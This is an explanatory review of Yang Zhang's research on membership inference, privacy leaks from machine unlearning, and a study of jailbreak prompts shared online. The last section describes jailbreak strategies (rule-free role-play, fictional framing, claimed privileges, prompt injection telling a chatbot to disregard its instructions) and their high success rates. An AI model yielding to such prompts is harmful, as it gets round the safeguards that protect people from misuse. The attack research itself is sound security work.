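# Yang Zhang's research on machine unlearning, jailbreak prompts and the misuse of AI models

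## Early research on what models reveal about their training data, 2017 to 2020

Yang Zhang is a computer scientist at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. His group studies how machine learning models leak private data, how attackers can subvert them and how people misuse them. Zhang finished his doctorate at the University of Luxembourg in 2016. According to his CISPA profile, he then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Backes, led a research group from 2019 and joined the faculty in 2020. He received tenure in 2023. Almost all of his papers have several authors and he is seldom the first author, so most of the results below are joint work.

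Some of his early work concerned location and social network data. *walk2friends*, which he wrote with Backes, Mathias Humbert and Jun Pang in 2017, inferred social ties from records of where people go. From 2018 the group studied a similar question in machine learning, namely how much an outsider can learn about a model's training data just by using the model.

### Membership inference

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, or hospital records by the procedure the patient needs. Its developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers in a collection of examples, called the training set. For a new input, the classifier returns the posterior, a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

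Classifiers are usually more accurate on their training examples than on new examples from the same source. This is called overfitting, and a simple measure of it is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on a separate test set. An overfitted classifier also tends to concentrate more of its posterior probability on one class for training examples. It might give one class a probability of 0.98 for a training photograph but only 0.6 for a similar photograph it wasn't trained on.

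Membership inference exploits that difference. The attacker already has a record, called the target sample, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Membership itself can be sensitive, even though the attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

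Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first attack of this kind on machine learning models. They assumed black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and read posteriors but cannot look inside the model. The obstacle is that the attacker needs examples of how members and non-members look, and has no list of the target's members to learn from. Their way round it was the shadow model, a model the attacker trains to imitate the target:

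1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and splits it in two.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on one half, if possible with the same commercial service that produced the target.
3. The attacker queries the shadow model with both halves and marks each posterior "in" or "out". Here the right answer is known, because the attacker chose the training set.
4. The attacker trains a second classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" posteriors from "out" posteriors.
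5. The attacker sends the target sample to the real target and passes the resulting posterior to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues used many shadow models and a separate attack model for each class. On models trained with 10,000 shopping records, their attack's median accuracy was 94% when Google's service had trained the model and 74% when Amazon's had, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge data from Texas, the median accuracy was over 70%. Much of this setup may have been unnecessary, since *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) described an attack that only compares one number with a threshold and came surprisingly close to matching the shadow-model attack.

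### How little the attacker needs

Zhang's first major contribution was to find out how many of these assumptions an attacker could drop. In *ML-Leaks*, a paper for the 2019 NDSS security conference, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) removed them in three stages and tested each stage on eight datasets of image, text, shopping, location and census data.

They reported precision (the share of records the attack labels as members that are members) and recall (the share of actual members the attack finds). Both depend on the attacker's threshold. For the attack without shadow models, they also used the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

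The first stage reduced the attack to one shadow model and one attack model. The attack model received only the three highest probabilities in each posterior, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, this attack reached 0.95 precision and 0.95 recall, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original method, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. The attacker also did not need to know the target's exact design. On shopping data, precision fell only from 0.89 to 0.86 when the shadow model's batch size, number of hidden units and regularization were set to half the target's values.

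In the second stage, the attacker no longer had data resembling the target's. Salem and colleagues trained the shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier, with 0.94 precision and 0.93 recall. The attack transferred from text to pictures because the attack model used only three sorted probabilities, which do not show the type of input, and because members and non-members fell into similar clusters in both datasets. The transfer failed where the clusters did not line up, as between handwritten digits and one of the shopping datasets.

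The last stage used no shadow models. The attacker looks at the highest probability in the target model's posterior and guesses "member" if it exceeds a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold by querying the model with random noise, which stands in for non-members. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets, but the method did poorly on others.

The 0.95 comes from a very bad classifier. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training photographs than on new ones, and it labelled only 22% of the new ones correctly. On census data, where the gap was 2 points, the same attack did no better than guessing. The paper is therefore strong evidence that attacks take few resources once a model overfits, but weaker evidence about how often models in use overfit that much. The one-shadow attack did, however, also work on Google's training service, where the customer cannot choose the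 type of model, with 0.90 precision and 0.89 recall on shopping data.

If overfitting causes the leak, reducing it should weaken the attack. Zhang and his co-authors tried dropout, which randomly disables connections in a neural network during training. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the attack's precision to 0.61 and its recall to 0.60, and reduced the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point. For models other than neural networks, they proposed stacking, which combines three models trained on separate data into one classifier. Stacking also weakened the attack, but often reduced accuracy more than dropout did.

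### Hiding the signal in the posterior

Dropout and stacking both require a new training run. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), which Zhang co-authored, proposed a defence that leaves a trained model unchanged and adds noise to the posteriors it returns.

The defender first trains their own membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, they then search for a small change to the posterior that brings this classifier's output to about 0.5, which is no better than a random guess. The change must not alter the predicted label, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. The defender applies the change with a probability *p* that keeps the average distortion within a limit ε. If the change has size *d*, then *p* is ε/*d*, or 1 when ε exceeds *d*; if the change would not help, *p* is 0. The same query always gets the same answer, so an attacker cannot recover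 the true posterior by repeating the query.

Without the defence, the best attack reached 81.1% accuracy on location data, 74.0% on the Texas hospital data and 63.3% on images of tissue samples. On the location data, enough noise made every attack that Jia and colleagues tried no more accurate than random guessing, without changing any predicted label.

That last property turned out to be the weak point. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) re-tested MemGuard and measured 69.1% attack accuracy on the location data and 74.2% on the hospital data, where the original tests had found 50.1% and 50.3%. One of the attacks in the re-test is almost embarrassingly simple: call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the expected accuracy of this attack is

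1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

MemGuard's location classifier had 100% training accuracy and about 60% test accuracy, so an attacker who sees only the predicted labels can infer whether a record was in the training data with about 70% accuracy. Noise that preserves the labels cannot change that. According to the re-test, the original evaluation was also flawed, because four of the six attackers knew nothing of the defence and the other two did not know exactly how it generated the noise. MemGuard still reduced the accuracy of the best earlier attack on the location data by 12 percentage points.

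Li and Zhang (2020) showed in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* that hiding a model's posteriors and returning only a label does not prevent membership inference. One of their attacks gradually alters the target sample until the predicted label changes. Members need larger alterations because overfitted models place their training examples further from the boundary between classes. The other attack labels the attacker's own data with the target model's answers and trains a shadow model on the result. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, this second attack reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for a baseline that treats every correctly classified sample as a member.

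Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, independently reached the same conclusion and broke the MemGuard defence. In their experiments, only strong regularization and differential privacy clearly reduced the leak. Strong regularization penalizes a close fit to the training data, while differential privacy adds noise so that any single record has a provably limited effect on the result. Both act during training and can make the model less accurate.

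### Comparing a model before and after an update

All of these attacks query one fixed model. But developers keep updating their models with new data, and an outsider can query a model before and after an update. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) asked in *Updates-Leak*, which appeared at USENIX Security 2020, whether the change in the model's answers reveals the new data.

The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to both versions of the model and subtracts one set of posteriors from the other. With ten classes, this yields 1,000 differences. The attacker then trains a shadow model, updates 10,000 copies of it with known new data, and records the differences for each copy. From these examples, a neural network learns to infer the new data from the differences.

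In the simplest test, the developer updated the model with a single new record, and the attacker tried to identify its class. The attack was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where guessing is right about 10% of the time. On Instagram check-ins from New York, which came from *walk2friends*, it was right 97% of the time, against 29% for guessing. Accuracy was still 89% when the attacker had trained on check-ins from Los Angeles instead. Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the record itself. For the photographs and the check-ins, the error was less than half the error from picking a random record of the right class.

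The leak was much weaker when the model was updated with 100 new records at once. The attack correctly identified the most common class among the new CIFAR-10 photographs 29% of the time, about three times the rate expected by chance, and its reconstructions were blurry. The researchers tested no more than 100 records and updated the model only on new data, whereas a real developer might mix old and new. The result is best read as proof that comparing two versions of a model can reveal information that neither reveals alone. Zhang's group soon applied the same comparison to models from which a record had been deleted.

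### Deleting a person's data from a model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten, which can require a company to take reasonable steps to erase their personal data on request. Erasing a record from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is harder, because training mixes that influence into all the model's internal numbers. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the record and its influence from the trained model. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea to Cao and Yang.

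Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined unlearning strictly. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A procedure counts as unlearning a record only if the models it produces follow exactly the same distribution as models trained without that record. Differential privacy does not meet this standard because it makes each record's influence small but not zero.

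Retraining from scratch ensures that a deleted record has no influence on the model. The developer removes the record, discards the original model and trains a new one, called the unlearned model, on the remaining data. This takes a great deal of computation when the model is large and deletion requests keep arriving.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which makes deleting a record take less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer divides the training set into shards and trains one model on each. The models classify an input by voting. Each record is in only one shard, so the developer retrains only that shard's model when a record is deleted. Within a shard, the developer adds the data slice by slice and saves the model before each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last version saved before the deleted record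 was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on shopping data 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder photograph set, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy (counting a prediction as right if the true class was in the top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about 2 points. Sharding also saves less time as requests accumulate, because they soon affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard.

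*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proved that SISA's guarantee holds when people decide on deletion without regard to the model's outputs. If they decide after looking at the model, the developer needs a modified version that assigns records to shards independently. SISA is still a common starting point, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on it to remove whole classes of data.

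### Language models and jailbreak prompts

Zhang's later work also deals with chatbots, which run on a different kind of model, the large language model. This is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, and it produces answers by making such predictions repeatedly. The text a user gives it is the prompt. Because the training text contains plenty of harmful material, developers add safety training, a further round in which the model learns to refuse requests such as those for instructions on building a weapon. Many also add filters that block harmful prompts or answers. A jailbreak prompt is text written to get around these safeguards and make the model answer requests it should refuse.

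## How deleting a person's data can reveal that it was used, 2020 to 2026

Retraining a model without a deleted record produces a second version, and an outsider who queried the first can query the second and compare the answers. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* was the first paper to measure what this comparison reveals about the deleted record. It was released as a preprint in May 2020, and the final version was presented at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2021. Min Chen and Zhikun Zhang are joint first authors, and Yang Zhang is the last author.

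This attacker only tries to learn whether the target sample was in the original model's training set, and doesn't try to reconstruct data as the attacker in *Updates-Leak* does.

### Comparing the two posteriors

The attacker sends the target sample to the original model, stores the posterior, and sends the same sample again after the model has changed. Take an invented example with three classes, where the original model returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the unlearned model returns (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The attacker can combine the two in several ways:

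- Joining them gives six numbers: (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.55, 0.30, 0.15).
- Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.15, −0.10, −0.05).
- The Euclidean distance reduces the difference to one number, √(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.19.

Before joining or subtracting the two posteriors, the attacker can also sort the original posterior's values from highest to lowest and put the other's values in the same order. This improved the attack in most of the tests.

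The result goes to an attack classifier that the attacker has trained on shadow models. The attacker trains a shadow original model, removes one record, retrains, and repeats this for other records. Each removed record gives a positive example, and records that were in neither version give the negative examples. Chen and colleagues used 20 shadow originals with 100 retrained copies each, but on census data five originals did about as well, and the number of copies hardly mattered.

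The best way to combine the posteriors depends on the model. Against a logistic regression model with little overfitting, joined posteriors never got above an AUC of 0.61, while the Euclidean distance alone reached 0.94 to 0.97. Against ResNet50, a large and badly overfitted image network, joining worked better, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with at most 0.60 for the differences. An overfitted model's posterior already shows signs of membership, and subtraction removes some of them.

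### Two measures of lost privacy

The AUC measures how well an attack works overall. Chen and colleagues also wanted to know how much worse off deletion leaves people than ordinary membership inference on the original model alone would. For each of *n* target samples, let *b* be 1 if the sample was in the original training set and 0 if not. Let *u* be the two-version attack's confidence that the sample was a member, and *m* the ordinary attack's confidence.

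DegCount (degradation count) is the share of samples for which the two-version attack leans further towards the right answer:

DegCount = (1/*n*) Σ [*b* · 1(*u* > *m*) + (1 − *b*) · 1(*u* < *m*)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. DegRate (degradation rate) is the average gain in confidence:

DegRate = (1/*n*) Σ [*b*(*u* − *m*) + (1 − *b*)(*m* − *u*)]

If the ordinary attack gives a deleted record a score of 0.52 and the two-version attack gives it 0.80, the record counts once towards DegCount and adds 0.28 to the sum in DegRate. The two measures need to be read together because a rise from 0.52 to 0.53 would count the same in DegCount. On one decision tree with little overfitting, DegCount was 0.85 and DegRate 0.28.

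### Which models leak most

In the main experiments, the researchers trained each original model on 5,000 records, then deleted one record at a time and retrained from scratch. The table gives some of the results. The gap measures overfitting, in percentage points.

| Training data | Model | Gap | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, two-version attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | Decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
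| Adult (census) | Neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY (check-ins) | Logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Insta-NY (check-ins) | Neural network | 25.5 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small image network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | ResNet50 | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | DenseNet | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Privacy loss is greatest in models that ordinary membership inference could not attack at all. A model that generalizes well gives similar outputs for members and non-members, so an attacker can't infer membership from one posterior. With access to the unlearned model as well, the attacker can compare the outputs for the same record with and without training on it, and detect even a small shift. Decision trees are especially exposed, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because removing one record can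 change the structure of the tree.

They concluded that the attack is relatively independent of overfitting. That fits the results for decision trees and logistic regression on the check-ins, but not those for neural networks, where the attack did well only when the network overfitted heavily. The digit classifier, which was 95% accurate on new images, leaked almost no information. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found the same pattern with a newer attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. On CIFAR-10, it sorted 38% of records correctly when neither version of the network overfitted much and 53% when both did, compared with 33% for guessing.

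The highest figure in the table, 0.983 for Insta-NY, is about deleted places rather than people, because each record in that dataset describes a place and its weekly pattern of check-ins. Of the datasets in the table, Adult most closely resembles the case of a person asking a company to delete their data.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs answers from the model both before and after the deletion, so they must choose a target and query the model before the deletion happens, unless the developer keeps old versions online. The other requirements are easier to meet. With shadow models trained on check-ins from New York and a target model trained on check-ins from Los Angeles, the AUC for logistic regression was 0.982. Shadow models trained on Los Angeles data would presumably work against a New York target too.

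Developers may also wait and delete several records at once. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten of the 5,000 check-in records, or 0.2%, together, the AUC for logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. They argue that real deletions rarely reach that share, noting that Google received about 3.2 million requests to delist web addresses in five years, a tiny part of its index. But it isn't clear whether the share or the number of deleted records matters, and 0.2% of a large company's records could cover thousands of people. Oddly, deleting ten records and adding ten new ones gave a higher AUC, 0.940, than deleting ten alone.

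Fu and colleagues found that group size had the opposite effect. Their attack became more accurate as the share of data deleted grew from 0.1% to 40%, which they attributed to larger changes in the model's predictions. They used a different method and attacked image networks trained on far more data, so both results can be right. But developers can't rely on batching deletion requests as a defence.

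SISA with five shards weakened the 2021 attack, probably because averaging the models dilutes the influence of any one record, and Chen and colleagues took this as a reason to use it. In the 2026 tests, SISA also gave no consistent protection. The newer attack sorted 82% of CIFAR-100 records correctly under SISA and 80% under full retraining. On TinyImageNet, a larger photograph set, the figures were 96% and 93%.

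### Defences

Chen and colleagues tested four defences on the logistic regression model for check-ins, where the undefended AUC was about 0.97:

| Defence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Return only the highest probability | about 0.95 |
| Return only the predicted label | about 0.55 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Differential privacy | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Returning only the highest probability fails because the attacker can spread the remainder evenly over the other classes and still run the attack. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes overconfident predictions less extreme. An attacker who can work out the constant can reverse the division, so this defence would probably be weaker against a determined attacker than the table shows. The 2020 preprint had found only one defence effective, which was to release the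 predicted label without any probabilities.

The label-only result is also weaker than it looks. To imitate an attacker who sees only labels, Chen and colleagues gave the predicted class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Deleting one record rarely changes the predicted label, so this attacker almost never sees a difference. Li and Zhang's label-only attacks, presented at the same conference, extract more information from labels. An attacker could recover much of the hidden signal by measuring, on the models before and after deletion, how far a sample must change before its label does. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that attackers can largely recover class probabilities from labels and left the improved attack to future work. According to *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2024), later researchers built an attack that infers from labels alone whether a developer has deleted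 a sample.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, label-only release was the weakest of three defences. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the share of correctly sorted records from 63% to 53%, even though their attacker used only the crude 1-or-0 substitution. Dropout lowered the share to 44% and reduced test accuracy by about five points. Differential privacy lowered it to about 34%, nearly chance, but test accuracy fell from 68% to 50% or less.

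### Attacks that need only the unlearned model

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than full retraining. It adjusts the original model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* that these adjustments leave traces that an attacker can find without the original model.

When the developer has deleted a whole class, the attacker trains the unlearned model on examples of a suspected class and counts the steps until it reaches 75% accuracy. The model relearns a deleted class faster than it learns one it was never trained on. For single records, the attacker first trains the model a little further on retained data or on similar records. Accuracy then rises more on deleted records than on new ones, and ordinary membership inference detects the difference.

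Across 11 approximate methods, the attack was up to 96% accurate on whole classes and 50% to 75% accurate on single records, where guessing gives 50%. The single-record attack needs access to the model's internal numbers. Without that access, it is ordinary membership inference. Both forms were close to guessing against models retrained from scratch. Full retraining therefore stops this attack, but it leaves the developer open to the 2021 attack, which compares an original model with a properly retrained one. Xiao and colleagues also proposed an approximate method that held the attack to about 54% accuracy or less and used 2 to 12% of the computation needed for retraining.

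Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, also work from the unlearned model alone. They train a second model on the unlearned model's own uncertain labels and use the two together to infer which class a forgotten image belongs to. This restores an ability the developer tried to remove, but it doesn't establish that a particular image was in the training data.

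Even retraining from scratch can fail to remove what a model learned from deleted data if the training set contains copies of that data. *Data Duplication*, a USENIX Security 2025 paper that Zhang co-authored, considers an attacker who gets duplicates of training records into the training set and then asks the developer to delete the duplicates. Because the originals remain, the retrained model still learns much of the same information.

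### People whose data stay in the model

The 2021 paper also tested whether deleting one person's data exposes the people whose data remains. After a single deletion from the check-in data, the two-version attack did better on the remaining records than the ordinary attack, but its AUC stayed below 0.6 for every model. Later work found much larger leaks after larger deletions.

In Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, the attacker is the person who requests the deletion. The attacker has 5% of the training data removed and then measures, for some other record, how much the probability of its correct class has changed:

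Δ = probability after deletion − probability before deletion

Here a small change suggests membership, because the model has memorized its retained records and stays confident about them, while its answers on unfamiliar records change more. The attacker uses shadow models to learn how Δ is distributed for members and for non-members, then picks the group in which the observed value is more likely.

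On CIFAR10, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on members and non-members) of 0.94, but the original model's confidence alone already gave 0.84. The network's accuracy on new photographs also fell from 81% to 67% after retraining, a large drop for removing one record in twenty, and some of the signal may come from that drop. Photographs of house numbers give a cleaner comparison, because the accuracy of the same type of network barely changed. The attack reached 0.82 on them, compared with 0.70 for either version of the network alone. Differential privacy stopped the attack but lowered the models' accuracy by 33 to 43 points.

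Fu and colleagues report that ordinary membership inference also identifies more of the retained records after a deletion. On TinyImageNet, the share of retained records that the attack labelled as members rose from 72% to 83% in one table and to 86% in another. That share is hard to interpret alone, because an attack that labelled every record a member would score 100%. Their three-way results are better evidence because wrong guesses about unused records count against the attack.

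A single user's data rarely makes up 5% of a training set, so this danger arises mainly when many people delete their data at once or when one client supplied a large share of the training set.

### How much membership inference matters

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that researchers have overstated the threat. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in a training set, and she finds a record in it that matches everything she knows about him. Unless the training set covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else who shares those attributes, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the training set covers everyone, Alice learns nothing new by finding that Neil is in it. She could still learn a confidential fact such as his income, but only if it is the same in all the matching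 records.

Domingo-Ferrer allows one important exception, a training set where everybody shares a sensitive condition. The argument is also weaker when the attacker holds a photograph or a detailed medical file, because few other people could match it. The argument applies best to tables like Adult, which has 14 attributes per person.

Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review, which he co-wrote, that found no membership inference attack meeting all four conditions that would make one worrying: the model doesn't overfit, the model is accurate, the inference is reliable and the attack needs only reasonable resources. The 2021 attack on the Adult decision tree comes closer than most, with an overfitting gap of 1.9 points, a test accuracy of 83% and an AUC of 0.882. But it needs both versions of the model, and with that AUC it may not be reliable enough when deletions are rare. For example, an attack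 might catch 90% of deleted records and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If one in 1,000 people the attacker checks had their data deleted, the attack would flag about 51 people per 1,000, only about one of them correctly. The risk is greater for someone the attacker already suspects of having had data deleted.

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. That seems reasonable for a model trained on ordinary purchases. A hospital that trains a model only on patients with one disease falls under the exception, and it has good reason to restrict access to old versions of the model after deleting a patient's data.

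### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leaks when developers update language models or delete data from them. Fu and colleagues tested Pythia-70m, a small model with 70 million parameters, after fine-tuning it (training it further) to classify text. After they deleted 2% of the fine-tuning examples and fully retrained the model, their attack sorted 74% of records correctly on a dataset of sentences and 64% on a dataset of news documents. Guessing would get 33%. The sentence classifier was easy to attack because it was 99% accurate on its training data and 46% accurate on new text.

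Large models may leak less about most of their training text. Domingo-Ferrer cites a 2024 study in which membership inference on pre-trained language models was barely better than guessing, while fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. The risk would then come mainly from companies that fine-tune a model on their own customers' records. None of these experiments compared a chatbot before and after a deletion. A chatbot that returns only text also does not give the attacker the class probabilities that the two-version attacks use.

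## Jailbreak prompts collected online and tested on chatbots, 2023 to 2024

People began sharing jailbreak prompts online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first academic papers on them mostly looked at fewer than 100 prompts from a single source, or generated new ones automatically. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead collected prompts that ordinary users had posted, traced how they spread and tested them on chatbots. Xinyue Shen is the first author and Zhang is the corresponding author. The paper's title comes from an early jailbreak prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now".

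The group released a preprint in August 2023 and presented a much larger version at the CCS conference in 2024. Their system, JailbreakHub, collected, analysed and tested the prompts.

| | August 2023 preprint | CCS 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| End of collection | May 2023 | December 2023 |
| Prompts collected | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreak prompts among them | 666 | 1,405 |
| Groups of similar jailbreak prompts | 74 | 131 |
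| Chatbot models tested | 5 | 6 |
| Test samples per model | 46,800 | 107,250 |

The test scores are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026, and set September 2026 as the end date for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

### Collecting and checking the prompts

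The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. Websites supplied 84% of all prompts, but the jailbreak prompts came more evenly from websites (509), Discord (469) and Reddit (425). The datasets supplied the other two.

The researchers mostly relied on users to identify jailbreak prompts. They took prompts that users had tagged "jailbreak" or something similar, and they took everything from forums and websites devoted to jailbreaking. The collection could therefore include texts that people had posted as jailbreak prompts but that didn't work.

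As a check, three labellers independently sorted 400 randomly chosen prompts, half regular and half jailbreak. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.925, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they evidently understood the term in the same way. But kappa doesn't measure whether they agreed with the users' tags, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often they did. The preprint gives the same kappa for the same number of prompts, so the check was probably done before more than half of the final collection was gathered.

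Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, called JailbreakHub's labels inaccurate and relabelled by hand the jailbreak prompts they took from it. They also objected that the regular prompts came from prompt-sharing forums and differ from what people normally type into a chatbot. This affects some of the comparisons. For example, the jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1.5 times the length of the regular prompts, but the difference from everyday messages is probably larger.

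JailbreakHub now looks small next to the collection in *SoK* (2025), which holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources.

### Groups of similar prompts

Users often repost a jailbreak prompt with changes. To find these variants, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score was above 0.5. Only 0.457% of pairs met this condition.

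An algorithm then searched for groups with many links inside them and few links to other groups. It found 131. The researchers call these groups communities, though each is a set of similar texts rather than people. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the number doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm.

About 91% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts. In these small communities, an average of two accounts shared the prompts over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and soon forget the others.

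The 11 largest communities use a few broad strategies, often in combination. Some of their prompts cast the model as a character without rules or place the conversation in a fictional world. Others claim special privileges, deceive the model or use prompt injection, which means telling it to disregard its earlier instructions. Many of the prompts resemble harmless ones written for role-playing games, so a filter that checks only a text's general meaning has trouble telling them apart.

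### Who shared them, and where

Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people who posted jailbreak prompts were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models as companies released them.

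Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Jailbreak prompts had usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, where companies might notice them. One community of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites.

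The preprint, with data only up to early May, had reported a different trend, a move from public platforms to private ones such as Discord. It also found that jailbreak prompts were getting shorter, while the 2024 version found that they were getting longer. Trends over a few months in 14 sources are evidently fragile. Nearly all the growth on websites came from FlowGPT, where the number of jailbreak prompts rose from 66 in the preprint to 405 in the 2024 version.

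### How the test worked

OpenAI's usage policy at the time listed prohibited uses of its models. Shen and colleagues took 13 of these as scenarios, including fraud, malware, hate speech, political lobbying and tailored legal advice, and left out child sexual abuse. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each scenario, and the researchers checked that the questions were relevant.

From each of the 11 largest communities, they chose five jailbreak prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest and two at random. They put every question to each model five times with every one of these prompts:

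13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples

The large total comes from combining 390 questions with 55 jailbreak prompts and repeating each combination. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, since a chatbot may answer a question once and refuse it the next time, but it doesn't make the 390 questions more representative of what people who misuse chatbots ask.

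The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden questions that the model answers instead of refusing:

ASR = samples in which the model answers the question / all samples

A reply that only describes the subject counts as a failed attack. For example, if the question is how to build a network of hijacked computers, a general explanation of what such networks are doesn't answer it.

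There were too many replies to grade by hand, so the researchers used ChatGLM, one of the six models under test, to decide whether each reply answered the question. On 400 samples, its decisions matched theirs 60.5% of the time without guidance and 89.8% of the time after it saw 15 graded examples. It mistook refusals for answers about as often as it mistook answers for refusals, so an average over thousands of replies should be more reliable than any single grade. ASR doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful to a criminal. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) cites later work showing that earlier evaluation methods overestimated jailbreak success.

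### Results on six models

The researchers also asked every question without a jailbreak prompt to get a baseline. The table gives each model's ASR averaged over the 13 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | No jailbreak prompt | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
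| ChatGLM | ZhipuAI | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly | Databricks | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

Users had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones worked on all six models. Dolly, however, had few safeguards to get around, since it answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak prompt.

The baselines are surprisingly high for the other models too. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The reason becomes clear from its scores on individual scenarios:

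| Scenario, GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Average of 55 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.632 |
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 |
| Malware | 0.087 | 0.640 |
| Legal opinion | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| Financial advice | 0.800 | 0.746 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 |

OpenAI's policy banned political campaigning, but GPT-3.5 almost never refused to help with it, so a jailbreak prompt could do little except make the model less compliant. Shen and colleagues read the replies and found that some of the prompts were badly designed for such questions. One gave the model a sexual role, and the model declined to write campaign emails because that was not part of the role. Without the jailbreak prompt, it had written the emails in detail.

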